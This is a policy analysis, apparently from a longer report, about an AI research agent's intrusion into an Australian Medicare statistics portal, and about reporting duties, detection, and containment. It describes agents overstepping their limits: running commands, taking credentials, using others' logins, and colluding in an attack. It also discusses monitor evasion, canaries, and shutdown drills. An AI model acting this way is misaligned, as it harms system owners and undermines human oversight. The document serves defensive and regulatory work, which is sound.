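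Services Australia's losses were probably staff time, investigation and repairs, and OpenAI could argue that the agency's neglect of an old website had contributed to them. Australian law also lets people sue for a serious invasion of privacy, and Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* mentions this as a possible claim after a data breach involving AI. Such a claim would not help here, because there is no sign that the agent reached anyone's personal information.

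Holding the United States responsible would be harder still. Under the international law of state responsibility, a private company's conduct usually counts as a state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. No public evidence suggests that the US government had any part in OpenAI's test.

### Whether a crime should require intent

Many lawyers would object to convicting a company of a serious crime for something it neither wanted nor knew about. A conviction expresses blame, and people who make honest mistakes with new technology deserve less blame than burglars. Broadening the hacking laws could also catch the wrong people. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit worried that a novel reading of the CFAA could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. Someone who asks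 an agent to shop for them should not become a criminal because the agent got past a check for automated visitors.

This is a good reason to keep intent as a requirement of the hacking offences. It is a weaker objection to a separate failure-to-prevent offence for companies, which would blame the developer for its own carelessness. Criminal law already does this in other dangerous work. For example, an employer can commit a crime by neglecting safety on a building site, even without intending any harm. Parliament could also limit the offence to developers of frontier models and to serious harm, leaving civil penalties for the rest.

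Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio doubts that any penalty would make much difference. He told Information Age that the threat of prosecution "has thus far not markedly prevented much in the cybersecurity world". This is fair for criminals who hide their names and work from countries that will not extradite them. But OpenAI has a known address, large assets and customers it wants to keep, so prosecutors could far more easily find it and collect a fine.

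Fines alone may not answer Walsh's complaint that AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them. A court could also order a company to suspend a type of test until an independent expert had approved its controls. Delaying a new model's training by several weeks might worry a developer more than a fine, because its competitors would keep working.

Laura Ellis of the security company Arctic Wolf told Information Age that legal liability would sharpen incentives but would not stop agents from going rogue, since prevention is also an engineering problem. That is true, but engineers need time and money to solve it, and the threat of prosecution gives managers a reason to provide them. However, heavier penalties could also discourage companies from searching their own logs, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare break-in, because they might expect criminal charges for whatever they found.

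## Who must report an agent's intrusion, to whom, and how fast

A developer that finds a break-in when searching its logs needs to tell the affected agency. The agency then needs to tell the national cyber authority, which needs to inform ministers, the legislature, the public and sometimes other governments. Existing law is strictest about agencies' reports to cyber authorities. It requires very little of developers before that step or of governments after it.

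### From the developer to the agency

OpenAI broke no known reporting deadline when it took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. US law also imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, although members of Congress have introduced a bill.

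Britain also lacks a duty to report incidents and near misses. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has a section on mandatory incident reporting. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the missing duty among ten weaknesses that the committee wants ministers to fix.

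Without a legal standard, OpenAI applied its own. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misalignment, which puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The company intends to publish an initial notice of such cases "as soon as possible". Telling the organisation whose system the agent entered is far more urgent than publishing the case.

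Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI notified Services Australia and Victoria's health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) on 24 September. OpenAI notified the AIHW last because it thought its agents had obtained only public data, which put the case below its disclosure thresholds. The company did not say what those thresholds were, but it did say that its agents had tried and failed to bypass the institute's access controls. A threshold based on what an agent obtained leaves out failed attacks, which can show an agency where to look for weaknesses.

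### The main reporting rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied to developers since 1 January 2026. OpenAI has its headquarters in California. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely follows California's definitions but takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds reporting deadlines. The other rules in the table apply to the organisation that runs the affected system or holds the data.

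| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
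| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |
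| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developer to the AI Office | The same events, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| FISMA and CISA's notification guidelines | US federal agency to CISA | Possible compromise of a federal system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | One hour after the agency's central security team identifies it |
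| FISMA's rule on major incidents | US federal agency to committees of Congress | An incident that meets OMB's definition of "major" | 7 days from having a reasonable basis to conclude that it occurred |
| Australia's PSPF and Information Security Manual | Government entity to ASD | A significant or externally reportable cyber incident | As soon as possible after discovery |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Operator of a critical asset to ASD | A cyber incident that affects the asset | 12 hours if it significantly disrupts availability, 72 hours for other relevant effects |
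| Australia's Privacy Act 1988 | Organisation that holds the data to the Information Commissioner and the people affected | A breach of personal information that is likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, with up to 30 days to assess a suspicion |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets separate deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but those deadlines would not cover a research agent.

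### The Medicare break-in under each rule

California's law did not cover the Medicare break-in. Nobody died or was injured, and the agent got past the portal's controls, not OpenAI's. The law treats a cyberattack by a model as a catastrophic risk only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's law would not cover the break-in either.

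The European rules are less clear. Reading files on a statistics website matches none of the harms listed in the AI Act. The code of practice fits better because it adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this breach was not serious, that the model was an experimental one the company had never released, and that nothing happened in Europe.

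In Australia, the Privacy Act did not apply because there is no sign that the agent reached personal information. The critical infrastructure law covers facilities such as hospitals with intensive care units, but probably not a government statistics site. That leaves the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) and the Information Security Manual, which bind Services Australia but not OpenAI.

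An American agency in the same position would have had a clear duty to report. FISMA defines an incident as an event that jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority", or that violates security or acceptable use policies. The definition does not mention intent, so it covers a research agent that strays outside its task as well as a spy. It would also cover the agent that used somebody else's login details to get Census Bureau data.

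The next table shows when each report would have been due if the rule had applied. It counts a developer's deadlines from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have recorded the event.

| Rule | Did the break-in qualify? | Due date if it had |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | 27 August |
| New York | No, and the law was not in force | 15 August |
| EU code of practice | Doubtful | 17 August |
| FISMA, if the portal had been American | Yes | Within an hour of the security team identifying a possible compromise |
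| FISMA's "major" rule, if the portal had been American | Probably not | 22 September, counting from the agency's confirmation of the flaw |
| PSPF and Information Security Manual | Probably | As soon as possible; Services Australia reported on 15 September |
| Critical infrastructure law | Probably not | 14 September, counting 72 hours from when staff opened the email |
| Privacy Act | No, on the evidence so far | About 11 October for an assessment |

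Under all three developer deadlines, officials in California, New York or Brussels would have received a report well before 10 September. But none of these rules requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, so OpenAI could have complied with all of them without telling Services Australia. Australia's new law should require notice to both the affected organisation and a national authority.

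It can also be unclear whether an event counts as unauthorised access. Bot Mutiny reports that the news site The Record examined archived versions of the portal and found that it had allowed guest queries since March 2025, so the agent may have done only what guests were allowed to do. The files it wrote may have been chart images that the portal generates for any visitor. That explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later account, in which the agent ran commands and retrieved credentials. Still, a company that wanted to stay silent could cite this kind of doubt as a reason. The duty to report should therefore begin as soon as a developer suspects unauthorised access.

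### When the clock should start

The email came 83 days after the break-in on either country's calendar. Prime Minister Albanese's widely quoted figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. Every fixed deadline for developers in the table runs from discovery or awareness, so none would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the break-in. A company could even gain from searching its logs slowly, because the deadline doesn't start until it finds the incident.

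A law could deal with this by also requiring developers to review test runs on the live internet within a set time. The parliamentary committee on AI has proposed embedded evaluators, who could also help. The committee recommended in a letter to Albanese on 12 October that these evaluators report incidents as well as safety findings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). An outside expert has less reason than an employee to leave a log unread. But a few experts could not read billions of runs, so they would mainly have to check whether the company's own search was working.

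The law must also specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in early September and did not mention the break-in. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had (The Straits Times). If the period started only when senior executives knew, a company could delay reporting by keeping the news from them. The period should start when the security team records the event, which in this case was no later than 12 August. A 72-hour deadline would then have brought the notice forward by 26 days.

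### Early notice or complete notice

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

The extra time did not make the notice accurate. On 10 September OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's public account, less than three weeks later, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency needs to know quickly when credentials have been taken so that it can change the passwords or keys before anyone uses them. If OpenAI had sent a short warning in August and corrected it as the investigation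 continued, Services Australia could have changed all the portal's credentials as a precaution.

European rules divide reporting into stages. Under the code of practice, a developer sends an initial report, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers central government bodies as well as important companies, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. In the early warning, the organisation says whether it suspects a malicious act, but it does not have to confirm this first.

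Early notice has drawbacks, including expense. Information Age reports that OpenAI is using about 7,000 specialised processors and spending more than US$500,000 a day to review its logs. If OpenAI had to warn a website's owner whenever an agent retried a blocked request, agencies would receive thousands of trivial notices and might miss the serious ones. It would be sensible to require an urgent notice when a developer reasonably suspects that an agent got past an access control, used someone else's credentials, or changed something on the server. Developers could report failed attempts in a weekly batch.

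The first notice can be brief. The agency needs to know the address of the affected page, the time, the request that worked, the internet addresses the agent used, whether the agent is still running, and a telephone number for someone who can answer questions. In September, Services Australia's specialists confirmed the flaw a day after they began testing, so they did not need a finished investigation to start repairs.

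Details of an unrepaired flaw can teach attackers how to use it, so there is also a security reason to delay publishing them, but not to delay telling the owner. In October, details of the PHP flaws leaked a day before the fix came out, and attacks followed within hours. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics. The owner is usually the only one able to repair the flaw, and the longer the owner remains unaware of it, the longer an attacker has to find it.

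Developers should tell the affected system's owner about an intrusion immediately, through a secure channel, and tell the public once the vulnerability is fixed. The report to the regulator could omit the technical method until then, since a central collection of unfixed flaws in government systems would be an attractive target.

### Recommendations 3 and 4

Australia's rapid review makes two recommendations about reporting. Recommendation 3 is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents (Bot Mutiny). This is much broader than a duty to report break-ins, because a model that deceived its testers without leaving the laboratory, or one that posted spam on a public wiki, could count as misaligned.

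The government has since promised to make incident notification mandatory, but has said only that companies must notify it "rapidly". A single deadline would not suit every incident. A break-in at a government server should be reported within a day or two, because something may need repair. Odd behaviour inside a laboratory could wait for a monthly report, which a regulator could use to look for patterns across companies.

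Recommendation 4 is for the government to explore protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections" for developers and others who disclose AI incidents and near misses, so that companies report in time. The existing Limited Use protections, which Australia put into law in 2024, cover information that an organisation voluntarily gives to ASD or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a cyber incident. Officials may use the information to help with the response, but regulators generally may not use it against the organisation that supplied it. Regulators can still act on evidence they obtain in another way.

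The existing scheme mainly protects victims of cyber incidents. A developer whose agent enters someone else's system is closer to the cause of the incident, so the current wording may give it little protection. According to Piper Alderman, the parliamentary committee's final report proposes extending the protection to information about possible unauthorised activity that companies must report. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties.

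Near misses are the best reason to protect those who report. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and they can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional breach if they report it within 10 days. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents. Investigators have learned from these reports about many hazards that they would otherwise have discovered only after a crash. An AI developer that stops an agent just before it enters a hospital's network would have similarly useful information, but without protection it would have good reason to withhold it.

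Barring the regulator from using a company's report could let the company escape penalties by confessing. The right to investigate independently is less useful here than in other industries because the developer often holds the only record of what its agent did. If the regulator could not use the report or the logs that came with it, it might have no other evidence. Parliament could reduce this problem by protecting the report but not the underlying logs, requiring companies to preserve those logs, and withdrawing protection from anyone who reports late or leaves out something important. It should also deny protection to companies that repeat a failure they have already reported.

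OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would accept mandatory reporting. Kwon said a legal standard would do what OpenAI had been trying to do by itself, and that society's representatives should make more of these decisions. David Masters, Anthropic's head of policy for Australia and New Zealand, said his company was open to such laws. Anthropic's own investigation had found no breaches of Australian government systems.

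Their support makes the law easier to pass, but both companies have business in Australia to protect. They have agreed to be the main customers of large data centres that developers plan to build there, which were awaiting clearance (The Straits Times). Agreeing to a duty in principle also commits them to little until parliament sets the deadline and decides which incidents count.

### Receiving the report

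A reporting duty on developers achieves little if nobody reads the reports. OpenAI's five-paragraph email named the affected statistics page. According to Tom's Hardware, Gallagher acknowledged that the inbox that received it also attracted hoaxes.

Services Australia opened the email in less than 36 hours, which was not slow by the standards for such inboxes. A 2020 CISA directive requires American civilian agencies to publish a policy for people who want to report flaws, and recommends that agencies acknowledge each report within three business days. But those standards are meant for researchers' bug reports, and an intrusion that has already happened calls for a response within hours.

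The remedy need not be expensive. Services Australia could have sent the inbox's messages to its round-the-clock operations centre, where staff could have called the company back on a known number to rule out a hoax. Agencies could also publish an emergency telephone number for AI developers and name an official responsible for answering it. A small agency without night staff could give ASD's number instead.

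Staff then need a rule for passing the report upwards. For example, a credible report that an outsider has run commands on a server could go to the agency's security chief within an hour, to ASD the same day and to the minister by the next morning. ANAO, the national audit office, reports that 82 per cent of Australian government entities rated themselves as having an incident response plan. Services Australia had also agreed to 10 of the auditors' recommendations on handling cyber incidents. Such a plan is of little use if the first warning sits in an inbox that the plan doesn't cover.

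Agencies should also talk to the company that sent the report. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email and a week after the agency had confirmed the flaw. Until then, its analysts were trying to reconstruct what the agent had done without asking OpenAI, the only organisation that had a record of it.

### From the agency to the cyber authority and ministers

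Services Australia told ASD on the day it confirmed the flaw, four days after opening the email. Like OpenAI, it checked the facts before sharing them. The Information Security Manual's "as soon as possible" leaves room for this, but the American one-hour rule does not, because even a *possible* compromise triggers it. The American approach is better for intrusions by agents. With earlier notice, ASD, which has more specialists than any single department, could have helped with the testing or asked other agencies whether they had received similar emails.

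The rule for telling ministers is also vague. Under the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, the head of an entity must notify the responsible minister "as soon as practicable" after learning of a significant issue that has affected it. The Act sets no number of days, so nobody had to decide whether it was lawful for the news to take nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

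Australia's parliament has no equivalent of the American rule on major incidents, and its members learned about the break-in when the public did. The American rule would probably not have helped. OMB has traditionally defined a major incident by demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public confidence or similar interests, or by a breach of personal information affecting at least 100,000 people. An agency whose portal lost some file names could reasonably decide that the incident did not qualify, and Congress might then read about it only in an annual report. Legislators writing laws on AI agents need to hear about unusual cases as well as harmful ones, and a confidential quarterly list would be enough.

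### Telling the public

Neither country has a general rule requiring the government to announce a breach that put nobody's personal information at risk. Australia announced the Medicare break-in 14 days after OpenAI's email and nine days after confirming the flaw. This delay is easy to defend because staff were repairing the server, and an early announcement would have encouraged others to attack it.

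The announcement's accuracy is harder to defend. Marles called the agents' contact with the three other Australian sites "entirely normal". Days later, OpenAI said its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics. It also said the New South Wales crime mapping tool had returned configuration details and logs (Bot Mutiny). OpenAI thinks it is unclear whether the Victorian material was meant to be accessible, so Marles may have been partly right. But the company had written to the Victorian health department two weeks before he spoke, so either its notice lacked these details or nobody had passed them to him.

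Ministers will often have to speak before an investigation ends, particularly if they fear that the company will speak first. They can limit the damage by separating what their own investigators have confirmed from what the developer has told them, and by publishing corrections. Agencies could also publish a short account of each intrusion within, say, 30 days of repairing the flaw, so that the public depends less on developers' accounts.

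### Telling other governments

No general rule obliges a government to warn another country that an AI agent has entered its systems. California's law allows officials to share incident reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. Within the EU, however, NIS2 requires the authorities to inform other affected member states about a significant cross-border incident.

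The June cases show why the wider gap matters. The US Education Department learned of the 17 June attempt on its database only when Transluce told it in late September. A description of the agent's behaviour in the Medicare case would have let American officials search their own logs for the same kinds of request in August, while the details were fresh and before any old logs had been deleted. They did not need to know about the Medicare flaw itself, which existed on one Australian website.

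The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries already exchange such warnings, but voluntarily. A developer's home government could pass each report to the cyber authority of any country whose systems appear in it. Small countries would gain most, because they lack Australia's leverage over developers. They may have to rely on the American authorities for a warning, and those authorities would currently need to hear from the developer first.

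## Whether agencies can detect an agent and contain it in time

No Australian government system is publicly known to have raised an alarm when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal in June. Services Australia had a round-the-clock operations centre but learned of the break-in from OpenAI 83 days later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the break-in was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age, and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That advice suits OpenAI's interests, but it is reasonable given that an agency missed an intrusion of this kind.

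An agency cannot count on such an email. Criminals do not send them, and a developer can send one only after finding the event in its own records. To stop an agent in time, the agency's own staff or software must detect it, decide what to do and cut it off.

### What an agent leaves in the logs

A web server normally adds a line to its access log for each request, recording the time, the sender's internet address, the page requested and a code that shows whether the server answered or refused. A person looking up the cost of a medicine might add a few dozen lines in ten minutes. An agent stuck on the same question may add hundreds. After a refusal, the agent often changes its request. It first tries another address or format, and sometimes later sends text that makes sense only as a command, as happened on the US Education Department's site.

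Other traces appear in other logs, and most have an innocent explanation.

| Trace | Where it appears | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of requests | Web server's access log | A search engine, or a researcher's download script |
| Many variations after a refusal | Access log and firewall log | A broken link or a badly written script |
| Text that works as a command | Firewall and database logs | An authorised security test |
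| A new file or an unexpected program on the server | The server's system log | Maintenance, or a chart that the website generates |
| Unusual outgoing traffic | Network log | A backup or software update |
| A login from an unfamiliar address | Login records | An employee who is travelling |

The Medicare agent would have produced at least three of these traces, because the portal refused some requests, ran commands sent through a public page, and stored a new file. The commands would have been the best basis for an alarm, since a public reporting page rarely needs to list the files on its server. The government has withheld its review's findings, so outsiders cannot tell which logs the portal kept or whether anyone had set up such an alarm.

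The number of requests is a weaker sign of an agent. An agent that controls an ordinary web browser sends a server much the same requests as a person would. If it opens a dozen pages and copies one table, the access log may contain nothing to distinguish it from a student. If it reaches the site through a web archive, the log shows the archive's address instead of the agent's.

Several agents can also divide the work so that no single address sends many requests. According to a METR investigation cited in Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then joined the July attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that checks each visitor separately could miss such a group.

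Agencies also have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents they learn about late. An agency that deleted its access logs after 60 days would have had none from 19 June when OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may update its general guide to managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If someone else's agent broke in, even better logs would show an agency only what happened on its own systems.

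### Ten practices for incidents with agents

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). This American guidance on test environments is also a plan for handling agents that exceed their instructions. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

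The document introduces the term "SI control incident", in which SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks explicit or implicit limits that its operator set on its task or to keep it under human oversight. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a system or its information. The Medicare break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Services Australia. An agent that made an unauthorised payment could cause a control incident without causing a cybersecurity incident.

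The definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, because the agencies treat an attacker's hidden text as an instruction. If a department's procurement agent obeyed text hidden in an invoice, the department might lose money, but the event would not count as a control incident. Departments that run agents therefore also need an ordinary cyber response plan for prompt injection.

Most organisations' incident response plans follow some version of NIST's general guide, SP 800-61. NIST first published the guide in 2004 and last revised it in 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). The ten practices build on it.

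**Preparing.** Practice 1 covers technical controls. To the familiar advice on least privilege and restricted networks, it adds precautions against a program that may work around its own limits. Developers should state the bounds of each task, run agents on single-use machines, confine communication between agents to approved channels, and restrict any route by which an agent could copy its model. Security teams, who usually ask whether an intruder might find a gap, should expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Practice 2 covers staff and organisation. Besides running the standard drills, developers should set criteria for near misses and open a channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour. The Education Department could have used such a channel to ask OpenAI about the requests tagged "oai".

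Ordinary monitoring covers computers and networks. Practice 3 extends it to the agent's reasoning, its outputs and the harness around the model, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practice also recommends canaries. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes these as a way to detect agents that have gained access outside their bounds. A canary might be a fake password stored where no permitted task would lead. Security teams already protect their logs from tampering, but under Practice 4 developers should also treat a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. If the monitor is itself a language model, text in that output could mislead it.

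After an ordinary intrusion, investigators preserve logs and copies of disks. Under Practice 5, a developer would also keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), earlier versions from the same training run, the test environment, and actions that the system rejected. People should verify the key facts. Models from a different family should cross-check them, which matters for OpenAI because its own models are helping it search its logs. To contain an intrusion, a security team would normally isolate the affected machine. Under Practice 6, a developer should automatically stop the agent's run and also pause similar agents, because copies of the same model may be doing the same thing elsewhere. It should also have a shutdown policy in case the monitors fail.

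Recovering from an incident normally involves restoring clean systems and repairing the flaw. Practice 7 adds a useful test, which is to replay the incident and see whether the new controls would have caught it. It also calls for "training-safe recovery" when the incident happened during training. Simply penalising a model each time a monitor caught it might teach the model to avoid the monitor, making the next incident harder to find.

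Ordinary plans also include notifying victims and authorities. Under Practice 8, developers should additionally give affected organisations' responders timelines and transcripts of what the agent did. This includes organisations whose systems the agent only passed through. Under Practice 9, after meeting any legal duties, developers should volunteer information to government about control incidents and near misses, and explain why the agent acted as it did. Under Practice 10, they should tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

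If OpenAI had followed Practice 8 in August, Services Australia's analysts would not have had to reconstruct the break-in themselves. But only the organisation running the agent can carry out most of the practices. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the document leaves victims dangerously exposed. As an executive at a security company, he has a commercial interest in this argument, but the gap in guidance for victims is real. The security training organisation SANS asks whether an organisation's plan specifies whom to call and what to request if a vendor's internal test breaches its systems. Answering that question would help to fill the gap.

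### An intrusion against the clock

Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* reports that intruders using agents can steal data within minutes of first gaining access. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, told the site that an alert can arrive in seconds but that the decision to take a working system offline "can still take an hour". These are a vendor's estimates. The best independent timing comes from Transluce's researchers, who found 40 seconds between the first odd guess and a failed attack on the Education Department's site.

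Suppose an agent first runs a command on a department's web server at 2.00 am, and monitoring software sends an alert 30 seconds later. At 2.08 the agent uses a stolen password to enter a second server. The eight-minute gap matches the average that the security company Elastic reported for attackers' first use of stolen credentials. Suppose also that the agent has copied the files it wants by 2.20.

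| Arrangement | Time of alert | Time to decide | First server disconnected | What the agent has done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive must approve | 2:00:30 | 60 minutes | 3:00:30 | Entered the second server and copied the files |
| The same, with a faster alert | 2:00:01 | 60 minutes | 3:00:01 | The same |
| The analyst on duty may disconnect | 2:00:30 | 5 minutes | 2:05:30 | Run commands on the first server |
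| Software disconnects the server | 2:00:30 | 5 seconds | 2:00:35 | Run a few commands on the first server |

Better detection software would gain the department 29 seconds and wouldn't change the outcome, while letting the analyst decide would gain 55 minutes. To protect the second server, someone has to act within seven and a half minutes of the alert, which leaves little time to wake an executive and explain the problem.

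All this assumes an alert. There was apparently none at the Medicare portal, so a faster decision would have made no difference. An agency in that position has to fix detection before it tries to speed up its decisions.

OpenAI faces the same problem with its own agents. In August it set a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring software flags an agent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert suggests a serious breach of security limits, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

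The process could take an hour, and the Medicare agent worked between about 4 and 5 am. OpenAI might therefore have paused the run only after the break-in, but it could have warned Australia the same day. In September the company proposed faster measures, including tamper-proof records of agents' activity and an alert that automatically pauses a run before it does harm (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

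In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. If the isolation holds, this would remove most of the danger that training runs pose to government websites. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack showed that isolation alone is not enough, so it also monitors all internal use of models with tools.

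### Automatic shutdown

The timed example seems to favour automatic disconnection. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate made a similar argument at an event on 2 December, according to MeriTalk. He has a commercial interest in the idea, because Appgate is developing a "kill switch" that would quarantine an agent when it behaves abnormally.

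The main objection to rules that take a service offline automatically is the harm they can do when triggered by mistake. A rule that did this twice a month, for half an hour each time, would take the service down for 12 hours a year. Few people would notice on a statistics website, but on a digital identity service each mistake could lock thousands of people out of their benefits or tax records. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos points out in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) that the person who gets an alert at 2 am at a water utility may have to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the supply. An attacker who learned what triggers the rule could also set it off deliberately to shut down the service.

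Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that cannot grasp the scope of an AI incident may suspend far more of its systems than necessary. For example, an agency that sees strange traffic but cannot tell which account an agent is using may have to switch off everything instead of cancelling that account.

Much of the disagreement concerns complete shutdowns, and smaller steps are easier to justify. Software could end a session, block an address, cancel a password or cut a server's outgoing connections within seconds, and staff could quickly reverse any of these. In the example, blocking the web server's connection to the second server at 2:00:35 would have contained the agent while keeping the public site up. A person could then have taken five minutes to decide whether to close the site.

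Automatic action also suits an agency's own agents. An agency can halt a procurement agent and have staff process the invoices until someone has checked the alarm, but it has to make sure the halt works. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are no longer doing anything. These checks are a better test than asking the agents whether they have stopped. The paper also recommends including agents that work as a team in the drills.

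### Who should decide to disconnect

Where a person has to decide, the agency should choose that person before an incident. Countershift, a six-step advisory programme from the FBI that Director Kash Patel publicised on 1 December, includes this idea. It aims to help organisations prepare, respond faster and report intrusions more easily. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that the programme's practical point about speed was to "decide in advance who has the authority to act" and give them the means to do so. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA also wants organisations to arrange authorisation in advance.

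The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reached a similar conclusion in a draft document based partly on a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs. Attackers using agents had already hit some of their organisations. According to Help Net Security, the draft lists approval chains that still need human sign-off and response teams designed for one incident at a time among the hardest gaps to close. It calls for business leaders to decide which of these approvals they can delegate to agents.

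An agency can decide in advance which containment decisions to delegate to software, though delegating all of them would be a mistake. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, recommends a decision tree whose first two questions are what the organisation can isolate without breaking a working service and what harm would result from doing nothing. A department could let software shut down a statistics site, let the analyst on duty shut down an online form, and require a senior official's approval to shut down a payment system.

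The senior official may be unreachable, so the plan also needs a default action. OpenAI's rule sensibly requires staff to pause the activity if they cannot show in time that the alarm is false. For most government websites, a similar rule would let the analyst disconnect the site if no senior official answered within five minutes. For a hospital or a water plant, the safer default may be to keep the service running and cut only its internet connection.

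A small agency may have nobody on duty at 2 am to use this authority. Eichenbaum and Thomas both want the US government to fund round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. Thomas thinks the federal advisories came late. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, Thomas argues, it should warn the fourth in time to act. An agency that ran the shared monitoring service would be well placed to give such warnings.

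### Decoys and smaller targets

Some national cyber agencies also advise measures that depend less on judging a visitor quickly. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends deception, according to Help Net Security. An agency can set up a honeypot, which is a fake system built to attract intruders, or a tarpit, which responds slowly to waste their time. It can also plant tripwires, such as a file or password that nobody should use. The Irish centre expects these measures to work because attackers' agents currently favour speed over stealth and will probably run into them.

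Decoys also reduce false alarms. An ordinary visitor has no reason to log in with a fake password hidden among a server's settings, so software could safely block anyone who did, whatever their motive. OpenAI later listed credentials among the things its agent retrieved from the Medicare portal. A planted password among them might have given the agency its first alert, but only if the agent had tried to use it.

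The Irish advice depends on a prediction about how agents behave, and that prediction may not stay true. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft warns that defenders will have to change their deception methods as attackers' tools change. An agent could learn to recognise common decoys, or its operator could tell it to avoid them.

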